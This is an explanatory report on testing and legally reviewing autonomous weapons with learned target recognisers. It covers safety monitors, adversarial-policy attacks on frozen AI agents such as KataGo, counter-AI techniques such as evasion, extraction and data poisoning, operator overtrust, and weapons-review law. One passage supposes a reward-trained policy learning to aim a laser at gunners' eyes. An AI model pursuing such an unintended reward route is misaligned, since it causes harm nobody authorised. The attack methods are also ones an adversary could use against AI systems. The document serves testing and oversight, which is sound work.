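Engineers can verify such checks because clocks and navigation systems measure time and position well. Jamming makes these measurements harder, but engineers can allow for the error. If an aircraft's position could be wrong by 2,400 feet after half an hour without GPS, the monitor can move the boundary 2,400 feet inwards. The monitor also has to account for where the missile could go after launch, not just where the aircraft is when it fires.

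A filter can keep adjusting a descent during flight, but once a missile has been launched, the filter can correct a mistake only if the missile can abort. Before release, the obvious backup action is to hold fire. That protects bystanders but could be disastrous for a warship with missiles approaching, so designers of defensive systems can't treat it as safe in every case.

None of these checks establishes that the object is a lawful target, although the law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Suppose engineers add a rule that the drone may attack only if its recogniser is at least 95% sure that the object is a tank. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank with 97% confidence, the rule allows the attack, because the monitor enforcing it relies on the same faulty perception as the rest of the weapon. An enemy may also manipulate the images to cause such errors.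 Even when the label is correct, the attack may be unlawful, because the tank's crew may be surrendering.

A second source of information could supply part of the check. A radar might measure the object's size and speed, or a receiver might pick up an airliner's transponder. This can help a great deal if the second source makes different mistakes from the first. The drone in the earlier example raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless objects, or 10,000 per million, while officials would accept only one wrong attack per million. The second sensor would therefore have to reject all but one in 10,000 false alarms. If one false alarm in 100 came from a vehicle whose shape and heat fooled both sensors, the drone would still attack about 100 harmless objects per million, 100 times the limit.

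Testers should therefore test the second sensor on the objects that the recogniser gets wrong. The sensor's error rate on ordinary objects could be far lower, which would make the combination look safer than it is. Testers also need to count the targets lost by requiring both to agree. If the recogniser finds 95% of tanks and the second sensor confirms 90% of those, the drone attacks only about 86% of the tanks.

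An operator can notice things that neither sensor measures, such as a white flag or children near the vehicle. But the operator's judgment is an independent check only if the operator has the time and information to disagree. Someone who sees the same blurred image with a box marked "tank" around it may repeat the recogniser's mistake. The operator also needs a working link to the weapon, which the enemy will try to jam. The designer has to decide in advance whether the weapon will hold fire or attack relying on its own recogniser if the link fails.

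## Running the operational test against an opponent that adapts

To catch a recogniser's mistakes, an operator needs enough time and information and a working link, and the enemy will try to deny all three. Testers run an operational test to find out whether ordinary troops can still fight with the weapon under those conditions. They put the weapon and its crew on a range with an opposing force and let the two sides fight as far as safety allows.

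### From plan to report

Suppose the drone that hunts tanks in a valley now has a supervised recogniser and a reinforcement-learned policy that flies it. The service's operational test agency gets involved long before the initial operational test. The Department of Defense lists five kinds of operational test. The first, an early assessment, may involve only analysing documents and early data. In later assessments, trained units take pre-production drones into the field. The initial operational test uses production-standard drones and informs the decision on full-rate production, and follow-on tests cover later changes. Programs on the "middle tier" route hold an operational demonstration instead. If the drones will go straight into regular service, the agency must plan that demonstration as strictly as an initial operational test.

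Testers take their scenarios from the army's own concept for using the drones. They also work out which functions the mission depends on and what an enemy could do to each. For this drone, those functions would include the recogniser, the navigation and the operator's link. Under the instruction, testers are to use the latest intelligence and include threats that themselves use AI.

The planning rules in Manual 5000.101 are useful here, even though the manual does not cover the flying policy. The Department of Defense wants the test plan to state when and how often developers train each model, and whether they train it during the test. If a contractor retrained the policy overnight between trials, as engineers did with the agents on the X-62A, testers would be evaluating several weapons and might report the results as if they came from one. They can avoid this mistake by recording a digital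 fingerprint of the policy's weights before each day's flying.

Before the trials, readiness reviewers should confirm that the weights being tested are the ones the army intends to field, that the crews have had the same training later crews will get, and that the opposing force's jammers and decoys are good stand-ins for the enemy's. Test organisations decide when to repeat the review after a significant disturbance to the program, and retraining the weapon's policy should count as such a disturbance.

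In a trial, a company of soldiers might have to stop an armoured column before it reaches a bridge. The opposing force drives the column and uses nets, smoke, decoys and jammers. Other people drive buses and farm trucks along the same road. Instruments score most of the shots, because testers can't fire live warheads at occupied vehicles.

For each engagement, testers need a record, timed by a single clock, of where every vehicle actually was, what the recogniser reported, what the drone did, and what the operator saw and ordered. Suppose a drone "attacks" a bus. The recogniser may have labelled the bus a tank. It may have labelled a real tank correctly, but the policy then lost track of the tank and followed the bus. Or the operator may have approved a target that the screen clearly showed was a bus. Each fault needs a different repair, and engineers could not work out which one to make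 from a record that lists only "wrong target".

The agency then judges the company equipped with the drone, not just the drone. If the drones destroy 80% of the columns they reach but the company gets a working drone over the valley on only 60% of missions, it stops the column on 48% of them. Weak batteries or slow repairs may explain the missions without a working drone. Testers count these problems under suitability, but they still let the column reach the bridge. A useful report also compares this result with how a similar company performs using its existing weapons.

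### Why an average score is not enough

Directive 3000.09 requires testing to provide confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Many tests use a fixed set of scenarios and report an average. If w(s) is the probability that the weapon wins when the enemy uses tactic s, and p(s) is the share of trials in which the opposing force uses that tactic, the average is

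average = Σ p(s) × w(s)

The testers choose p(s) in the test, but in a war the enemy chooses it. An enemy who knew every w(s) would always use the tactic with the lowest w(s).

Suppose the opposing force uses 20 tactics equally often. The drone wins 95% of the time against 19 of them and 10% of the time against the other, for an average of about 91%. In a test with one trial per tactic, it would lose about two trials, which might look like ordinary bad luck. An enemy who discovered the weakness could use only that tactic and bring the drone's success rate down to 10%.

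Armed forces have always had to deal with opponents that adapt. Pilots drop flares to distract heat-seeking missiles, and designers respond with better seekers. Those designers know that the missile follows heat, so they can guess what the enemy will try. But nobody can read a learned policy's weights and list the tactics that would defeat it. Every copy also has the same weaknesses, and a frozen policy keeps them, whereas a human pilot who loses to an unusual manoeuvre will probably warn the rest of the squadron.

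The right measure of the drone's performance lies somewhere between the average and the theoretical worst case, depending on how much the enemy can learn about the weapon and how quickly. The worst result that any imaginable opponent could inflict would be too strict a standard, because the directive limits the test to realistic and practicable countermeasures.

### Opponents trained to beat a frozen agent

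Experiments with games give some idea of how much an opponent can gain by learning. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, used simulated humanoid robots that another team had trained by playing them against each other. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker to beat it. The blocker could affect the runner only by moving its own body, not by tampering with the runner's software or senses.

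The blocker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had. It learned to collapse on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner almost always got through, so the blocker had been winning because the sight of it made the runner fall over, not because it was physically in the way.

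They then retrained the runner against this blocker. The runner learned to beat it, but a newly trained blocker found another way to win.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that even a very strong system can lose to an opponent trained to exploit it. The researchers attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They kept KataGo from learning further and trained an opponent against it, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The opponent played Go badly by normal standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength by leading it into positions it misjudged. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and beat a KataGo program without a computer's help.

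A tester who judged the Go program KataGo by its record against ordinary strong players would have expected it to win almost every game against an attacker trained to beat it. That prediction would have been wrong even if the record included a thousand straight wins, because none of those opponents played the way the attacker did. The usual sample-size formula assumes that future opponents will resemble those in the test.

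Researchers have had limited success with defences. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained agents against a varied population of opponents in two simple games. Attackers could still beat these agents but needed more training to do so, and larger populations gave more protection.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences for Go programs and trained a new attacker against each defended program.

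| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-made examples of the known attack to the training games | 91% |
| Training attackers and defenders in turn, over several rounds | 81% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against known attacks. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original attack, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without correcting the underlying misjudgement. Go is a favourable case for a defender because it has simple rules, no sensor noise and programs far stronger than any human.

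These results do not predict how often a real weapon would lose. The attackers could play a frozen opponent an enormous number of times and lose without harm. An enemy in the field has a limited number of engagements, and its soldiers die in the failed ones. A tactic that depends on a precise movement may not work in wind and mud, and soldiers who confuse a drone by lying in the road are still exposed to artillery.

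An opponent's access to the weapon is probably the most important difference, and it varies by weapon. An air force may keep an expensive uncrewed fighter away from enemy territory for years. Cheap attack drones will crash in large numbers, each carrying the learned policy on its processor. An enemy that extracts a working copy can practise against it in a simulator, much as Wang and colleagues practised against KataGo. Encryption may delay extraction, and testers should find out for how long.

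Testers should not treat a high average score as evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. If the developers repair a weakness, testers should test the new version against a newly trained attacker, because withstanding the old attack proves little. They should also let the opposing force try tactics that look foolish, since both successful attackers played badly by ordinary standards.

### Giving the opposing force time to learn

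People can find such weaknesses without machine learning. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test of a system for detecting people. Engineers trained it for six days while a group of Marines walked around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the device undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The Marines had spent several days around the system, and nobody had told them to behave like a normal enemy.

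Opposing forces in exercises often have less freedom than a real enemy. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next, because thousands of people still had other things to practise. But an operational test that does the same cannot show how the weapon performs against an enemy who adapts.

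A better design keeps the weapon's software frozen while the opposing force learns between sets of trials. The opposing force fights the first set with tactics that intelligence analysts attribute to the enemy, then studies the results, rehearses and fights again. Before the last set, the opposing force receives several of the drones, as though it had captured them. A technical team can then train simulated opponents against the drone's policy and pass on any tactics that work. The opposing force has to try those tactics on the range, because a simulated opponent may have learned to exploit an error in the simulator's physics rather than a weakness in the drone.

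The drone company should have the same time to learn as its opponent. Its soldiers may change their tactics, for example by approaching from another direction, as they would in war. If the developers claim they can deliver a new model within a week in wartime, the agency could test that claim in a separate trial, but it should treat the new model as a different version.

An official who does not work for the program manager should decide which countermeasures are practicable and publish the reasons in the test report. An opposing force that hides beside the range's safety boundary, where the drone may not fly, is exploiting the range rules. But using 200 decoys is legitimate if intelligence suggests that the enemy could afford them.

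For weapons within its scope, the manual requires live-fire testers to include several "counter-AI techniques". These include evasion (deceiving a model while it is in use), extraction (getting information out of it) and data poisoning (corrupting its training data). An opposing force on a range can attempt the first two, but poisoning happens earlier, so testers need to examine the training data for it. A program with a reinforcement-learned policy could adopt these requirements voluntarily.

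The agency should report each stage separately. Suppose the trials end like this:

| Opposing force's preparation | Enemy it represents | Company stopped the column | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence briefing only | One meeting the drone for the first time | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| Three days with recordings of earlier trials | One that has fought it for a few weeks | 14 of 20 | 46–88% |
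| Two weeks with captured drones and a simulator | A capable state that has recovered several | 6 of 20 | 12–54% |

Together, these results give 38 successes in 60 trials, or 63%. That figure does not measure performance against any particular enemy, and it depends on how many trials the testers ran in each stage. If they had run 40 trials in the first stage and ten in each of the others, the same success rates would have averaged 77%.

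From the separate figures, a commander can expect good results at first and much worse ones once the enemy has had time to study the drone. The army might still buy it and plan to replace the policy every few weeks. The intervals are wide, and the company learned during the test as well as the enemy. But the difference between the first and last rows is much too large to be explained by chance.

The report should also describe how the drone failed. If it circled the valley without attacking, the company lost a bridge. If the opposing force tricked it into attacking buses, the same 14 failures would be a much stronger reason not to field it. A column that can fool the drone only by leaving the road and moving at walking pace may still be delayed long enough for the company to achieve its purpose.

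If the opposing force finds no weakness, testers should report who looked, for how long and with what access. They can also test the opposing force by giving it a version of the policy with a known flaw and seeing whether it finds it.

### Whether the crew can predict, notice and intervene

The opposing force will try to deceive the crew as well as the machine, so testers should measure how both perform in the same trials. For systems it covers, the manual asks how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it does not perform as expected. It also asks whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

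To measure how well an operator can predict what a drone will do, testers can stop a simulated mission at random moments, blank the screens and ask what the drone is about to do. They then resume the mission and compare the answer with what the drone does. Mica Endsley developed this freezing technique in the 1980s to measure pilots' awareness. An operator who predicts the drone well in clear weather but no better than chance when it is being jammed may not realise that anything has changed.

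To measure how well an operator intervenes, testers need a drone that makes enough mistakes. A good drone may make few during the live trials, so testers insert some in a simulator, for example by labeling a bus as a tank. They count how many of the drone's errors the operator stops and how many of its correct attacks the operator stops needlessly. They need both figures because an operator who stopped every attack would catch every error but make the drone useless.

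Operators can react fast enough on average and still intervene too late in some cases. Suppose the drone displays its target for eight seconds before it attacks, and a command takes one second to reach it. Operators then have seven seconds to notice an error and respond. If they take five seconds on average, but one in five takes longer than seven, a fifth of the interventions come too late. If operators notice 70% of the errors, they prevent 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the wrong attacks. A drone that selects a wrong target once in 50 missions would then make about 0.9 wrong attacks per 100 missions, just under the officials' limit of one.

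Operators will probably notice fewer errors in the field than in the simulator, which would make that calculation too optimistic. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An operator who has just seen ten mislabelled buses in the simulator will look carefully at the eleventh. If the share of errors that operators notice drops to 40% in the field, the drone makes about 1.4 wrong attacks per 100 missions and exceeds the limit. Testers should therefore include some long sessions in which almost nothing goes wrong.

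People also tend to defer to a machine that disagrees with them. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. When one of the images reappeared, they had to say how it had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision. They were right about 70% of the time before hearing the robot and about 50% of the time afterwards.

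The volunteers were not soldiers and saw each image only briefly, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. Trained crews might do better, but an operator with a blurred picture and a few seconds to decide faces similar conditions. Human review adds very little protection if the operator defers whenever the machine disagrees.

A short training course may not stop crews from relying too much on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. An army should therefore test crews who have had exactly the training it plans to give, because testing novices or the program's own experts would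 not show how those crews will behave.

Trained crews have trusted automated weapons too much in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Testers learn more about misplaced trust by counting the system errors that crews stop than by measuring how relaxed the crews are.

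### Who judges the result

No Pentagon rule sets how many days an opposing force must have to learn, or how many drones it may take apart. The service's operational test agency proposes these details. If the weapon is on the joint oversight list, DOT&E can refuse to approve a plan in which the enemy only follows a script. The strength of the test therefore depends partly on how many weapons DOT&E oversees and on whether its staff have time to read the plans closely.

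Congress created the Pentagon's weapons testing office in 1983, after failures that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and poor test results for the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised the office in May 2025 and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. GAO examined what happened next in a June 2026 report. Some of the 126 posts had been empty before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that GAO found 106 had been filled, while DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* cites a defence official's lower figure of 82 civilians. By either count, the cut required most of the civilian staff to leave.

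Hegseth said in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told reporters that the change would return the office to the oversight role Congress had intended and give the services more trust. Military Times reported that in November 2025 Hegseth described the wider policy as accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations.

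A reasonable argument for the cuts is that the services already have independent test agencies, and that a second layer of review can delay drones that would protect people. But the argument depends on what the office's staff were doing, and the Pentagon has not published its review of the office. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the memorandum omitted who had carried out that review and why 30 was the right number. The official also worried about the effect on testing AI and autonomous weapons, and thought the cuts might even delay programs.

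The decision may have had another motive, since unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said that the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system had partly prompted it.

The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that their gaps in expertise included electronic warfare. This gap is serious for tests of learned weapons because jamming is among the first countermeasures an enemy will try. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended, and they had less space in secure facilities for work on classified programs.

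The office has recovered some of its posts. It had 45 by September 2025 and still had 45 in January 2026. The cyber program fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine, but the area covering land warfare, which would presumably oversee an army's tank-hunting drone, fell from 19 to four and had only five in January. Amy Henninger became director on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. At a hearing the previous July, she had called for testers to be involved in programs from the start and for ways to monitor AI performance over time, Defense One (2025) reported. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how many staff it needed.

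Members of Congress from both parties have asked for explanations. *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee wanted to know the reasons for the cuts within weeks. Congress then required the Pentagon, in the fiscal 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also told the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of an appropriations law, but the report had not arrived by May 2026.

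Senator Warren's office (2026) published the fullest statement of the critics' case, a letter to Hegseth from Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats. They argue that the cuts put troops' lives and taxpayers' money at risk. They also want the test office to put its annual reports back online. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and they argue that Congress always meant the public to see it.

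GAO's evidence is more limited than the letter suggests. Most of it comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in showing that their work is necessary, and it includes no confirmed case of a missed fault. But such a case would be hard to find after only a year, because operational tests take a long time to plan and their results often stay secret.

Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of "middle tier" programs, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on DOT&E's oversight list. Action officers told GAO that the services might use the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A drone that had learned to select targets would still need an operational demonstration if it were in one of the other 95 or so programs, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply. But the service that wanted the drone would also decide how much the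 opposing force in that demonstration could learn, and DOT&E would not have to approve the plan.

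## Reviewing whether the weapon is lawful

Lawyers employed by the armed service that wants a new drone decide whether it is lawful, in an examination called a weapons review. No design document lists what a learned recogniser looks for, so the lawyers depend on test results and have to know which ones to ask for.

### Who has to carry out a review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon for one setting and rule it out for another. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so lawyers should start before the design is final. A state that buys a finished drone abroad can't simply rely on the seller's review. Reviewers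 judge the weapon's normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every way troops might misuse it.

About 175 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Australia. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. Customary law still forbids these states from using indiscriminate weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether it also requires them to review weapons.

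The protocol doesn't specify who should conduct the review or how, and no outside body checks the result. States don't have to publish their reviews and rarely do. Many parties may not carry them out at all. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024), a report on a meeting of government and other experts in Sydney, describes the practice as "far from universal".

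The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. DoD Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires an authorised lawyer to check that a weapon the department intends to acquire is consistent with treaties, customary law and the law of war. DoD Directive 2311.01, on the department's law of war program, extends the check to modifications. The Pentagon can change its own directives, whereas a party to the protocol would have to withdraw from the treaty to end its duty to review weapons.

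The two American directives require reviews of weapons, but Article 36 also covers methods. This difference could matter for a missile that locks on after launch, because crews who start launching it from farther away change the method without modifying the missile. American lawyers also advise commanders on plans and rules of engagement and might notice the change while doing so, but they may not have the missile's test data.

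### Four questions and the evidence they need

| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty specifically prohibit the weapon? | Design documents, and test records of what sets the weapon off |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | Live-fire results and medical data on wounds |
| Is it indiscriminate by nature? | Error rates under the most favourable conditions in which anyone intends to use it |
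| Can troops use it lawfully in the intended circumstances? | Error rates in each environment, the number of civilians and civilian objects there, and trials of whether crews can stop a wrong attack |

Whether a weapon is specifically prohibited depends partly on which treaties the state has joined. The United States, for example, has not joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Reviewers can usually tell from the design whether a prohibition applies, but a learned model may make this harder. Suppose a drone can land beside a road and explode when its recogniser detects a vehicle. If the recogniser sometimes reacts to people on foot, a state that has banned anti-personnel mines would want to know how often this happens and whether the developers intended it.

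Intention also matters under the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. If developers reward a policy for stopping enemy gunners from aiming, the policy might learn to point a laser at their eyes. Nobody would have designed it to do that, at least in the ordinary sense. A reviewer who read only the specification would miss the problem, so testers should record where the policy points the laser.

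The rule against **unnecessary suffering** forbids weapons that injure combatants more severely than their military purpose can justify. It mostly concerns the warhead. A learned recogniser affects which objects the drone attacks but has little effect on the wounds, so a drone with such a recogniser and an ordinary warhead seldom raises a new issue under this rule.

A weapon is unlawful if it is indiscriminate by nature, which means that troops cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon normally passes this test if troops can do both in at least one set of conditions. The test therefore excludes very few weapons, and one whose target recogniser works well only in the desert would probably pass.

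**Lawful use in the intended circumstances.** An attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. The expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions, including cancelling an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Commanders normally apply these rules to each attack, so under the Pentagon's law of war manual, reviewers ask the first three questions and then consider whether the weapon needs restrictions on its use.

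This division of labour works well for a rifle, because the soldier who fires it chooses the target. When an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, its developers have already made much of that choice through the training data and the reward. The commander decides where and when to launch the weapon but can't correct how it identifies tanks. Somebody has to check this before the commander gets the weapon, and the weapons review is the obvious place to do it.

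### A weapon that cannot be aimed and a weapon that errs

All weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. Bombs miss, and soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. If troops can aim a weapon, the law treats its occasional errors differently from the use of a weapon that nobody can aim well enough.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered this difference in 2007, when it ruled on the Orkan rockets that Serb forces in Croatia had fired at Zagreb in 1995. The rockets were unguided and scattered hundreds of small bombs. They were fired from near their maximum range, where they could miss by roughly a kilometre. The tribunal concluded that the rocket could not hit a specific target in the city. The judges relied on both the rocket's characteristics and the distance from which it was fired, so their reasoning doesn't imply that every use of the rocket would be unlawful.

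A shell that misses usually lands near its target, so a commander can draw a circle on the map and look for civilians inside it. But a drone whose recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank may hit the bus precisely, several kilometres from the nearest tank. The commander therefore needs to know what is in the whole area the drone will search.

No rule of the law of war states how often a weapon may select the wrong target. The one prominent attempt to set a figure for accuracy came in 2011, when trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a margin of 200 metres to decide whether Croatian artillery had been aiming at military targets in several towns. The appeals judges rejected the margin the following year because the trial judges had not explained where it came from.

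States can agree on numerical limits for weapons when they want to. Under a 1996 protocol on mines, at most 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an aircraft or gun scatters may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A single treaty limit on a recogniser's error rate would be hard to write and easy to meet with a convenient test set, because the error rate depends on the place, the season and what the enemy does, while a mine's timer works in much the same way anywhere.

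Test results can also change what a commander is responsible for. Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them, so many honest mistakes are not violations. But a commander who launches 1,000 drones with a measured error rate of 1% can expect about ten wrong attacks, without knowing which ones they will be. It is legally unsettled whether the commander may count these attacks as expected civilian harm and weigh them against the military advantage. The objection is that this weighing was meant for harm incidental to an attack on a military objective, and here the drone attacks the civilian object itself. Until this is settled, a reviewer should at least tell commanders how many wrong attacks to expect.

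### One recogniser at sea and in a town

Consider an uncrewed aircraft that searches for launchers for anti-ship missiles. The enemy mounts the same launcher on small boats and on trucks. The aircraft fires at anything its recogniser reports as a launcher, without asking anyone, and the navy wants to use it both on the open sea and in a port town. Testers give the reviewer these results:

| | Open sea | Town |
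|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless objects reported as launchers | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |
| Harmless objects per launcher in the intended area | 10 | 2,000 |

The first three questions are straightforward. No treaty bans the aircraft, and its missiles carry an ordinary warhead. The aircraft isn't indiscriminate by nature either, because at sea nearly all its attacks would hit launchers.

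For the fourth question, the reviewer needs to know what share of the aircraft's reports would be wrong. At sea, for each launcher in the area, the aircraft makes on average 0.95 correct reports and 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 wrong ones:

0.01 / (0.95 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

In the town, it makes 0.8 correct reports and 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 wrong ones:

40 / (0.8 + 40) ≈ 98%

The aircraft would probably use up its missiles on ordinary lorries before it found a launcher, so the reviewer refuses to approve it for use in the town.

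A better recogniser might not change that decision. If the developers cut the error rate in the town to the 0.1% measured at sea, about 71% of the reports would still be wrong, because the town has so many more harmless vehicles. To bring the share of wrong reports down to the 1% at sea, the recogniser could mistake no more than about one harmless vehicle in 240,000 for a launcher. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, testers would have to show it more than 700,000 independent harmless vehicles without an error.

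The navy might offer to have an operator approve every attack in the town. That would make the weapon semi-autonomous, and the reviewer would need different evidence. The operator would face 50 false reports for each real launcher, so trials would have to show that operators could reject nearly all the false reports under realistic pressure.

Approval for the open sea isn't automatic either. Ten errors in 10,000 vessels are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 0.17%, which would make 1.8% of the reports wrong. The reviewer should use the higher figure. The reviewer should also consider what "open sea" means, because on a busy fishing ground with 200 harmless vessels for each launcher, about 17% of the reports would be wrong, and where there is no launcher, every attack would be on a harmless vessel.

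The reviewer therefore turns the test conditions into conditions of use. The navy may launch the aircraft only 50 nautical miles or more from the coast, in weather the tests covered, when intelligence places a launcher in the area and radar shows no more than ten other vessels there. The approval for each flight lasts an hour, because a fishing boat at ten knots covers ten nautical miles in that time. The kind of monitor that keeps an aircraft within its boundaries can enforce the distance from the coast and the time limit, but the commander has to check the other conditions.

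Average test results can hide some dangers. For example, the 10,000 test vessels may not have included any hospital ships, which have special protection. The reviewer can ask testers to add images of hospital and rescue ships, or ask engineers to block attacks on any vessel above a certain length. Surrender is harder to deal with because a launcher boat looks the same after its crew has surrendered. The navy would need a way to call off the attack and someone who could see what the crew was doing.

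Another reviewer could refuse the aircraft at sea as well. A 1% error rate may mean a missile hitting a fishing boat with six people aboard, and nothing in the law makes that rate acceptable. The reviewer in this example might approve it because the navy's alternative is an older missile that homes on the first large radar echo it finds, which would hit more civilian vessels. That reason is sound if someone has measured the older missile's errors, but armed forces often haven't. The learned weapon may therefore be judged more strictly than the weapon it replaces, or more leniently if officials assume the old weapon was worse.

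### How Britain, Australia and Sweden do it

In a statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United Kingdom said that it, Australia and the United States had all submitted papers on how they carry out their reviews.

According to a short guide the British Ministry of Defence published in 2016, military lawyers at its doctrine centre in Shrivenham examine a weapon at several points in its acquisition, so they can raise a problem before the ministry signs the main contract. Besides specific bans, unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, they consider severe damage to the environment and how the law may develop during the weapon's life. That last item is useful for autonomous weapons because a drone the ministry buys today could still be in service when a treaty on them takes effect. The government also included autonomous weapons in a voluntary report on humanitarian law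 in October 2024, according to the United Kingdom's submission to the UN. It doesn't publish the reviews, so outsiders can't see what the lawyers concluded.

Australia described its review process in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. A second paper, in 2019, presented the review as one part of a "system of control" that runs from design and testing through training and rules of engagement to the assessment of each operation. This approach suits a learned weapon fairly well, because a reviewer who approves an aircraft for the open sea depends on others to write the 50-mile limit into orders and train crews to follow it. But with so many stages, a limit can also be left out of one, and each office may assume that another is enforcing it.

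The Australian government has also brought together reviewers from different countries. Experts from eight states, including Norway, Sweden, Singapore and the United States, attended the Sydney meeting in April 2024. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts again presented their practice. These exchanges help small states that have never reviewed an AI system, but most of the states that attend are already willing to carry out reviews.

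Sweden, which like the United States began its reviews in 1974, uses a committee of lawyers, military officers, doctors and specialists in weapons technology. A committee like this could examine the sea and town results with the help of a member who knows why 10,000 images of vessels may not count as 10,000 independent trials.

### Whether national reviews are enough

States and lawyers disagree about how much of the problem such reviews can solve. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans should control such weapons. The United Kingdom had earlier argued that states gain clarity by working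 out how existing principles apply to these systems, and had tried to do so in a joint proposal with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

The launcher example partly supports this view. A reviewer applied ordinary rules to one test report and reached a different answer for each environment, whereas a ban on the whole class of weapon would treat every environment the same. If the aircraft really is more accurate than the missile it replaces, such a ban would also lead to more civilian deaths at sea. General rules also don't go out of date when engineers adopt a new training method.

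But the example assumed a competent reviewer with honest data. A state can choose a convenient test set, accept a 10% error rate and keep the whole review secret. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the provision, reported that civil society organisations and a few states already questioned whether improving national reviews was the best approach to autonomous weapons. Only six states had by then outlined their procedures in the talks.

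The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, wants new treaty rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and wanted states to limit the targets of the rest to objects that are military "by nature".

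The ICRC's limit would restrict these weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", a phrase from the legal definition of a military objective. A tank is military by nature. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance when soldiers start firing from it, and becomes civilian again after they leave. A recogniser can learn what tanks look like, but it can't tell from the shape of a farmhouse whether soldiers are using it. The limit would therefore keep these weapons to targets they have some chance of identifying correctly.

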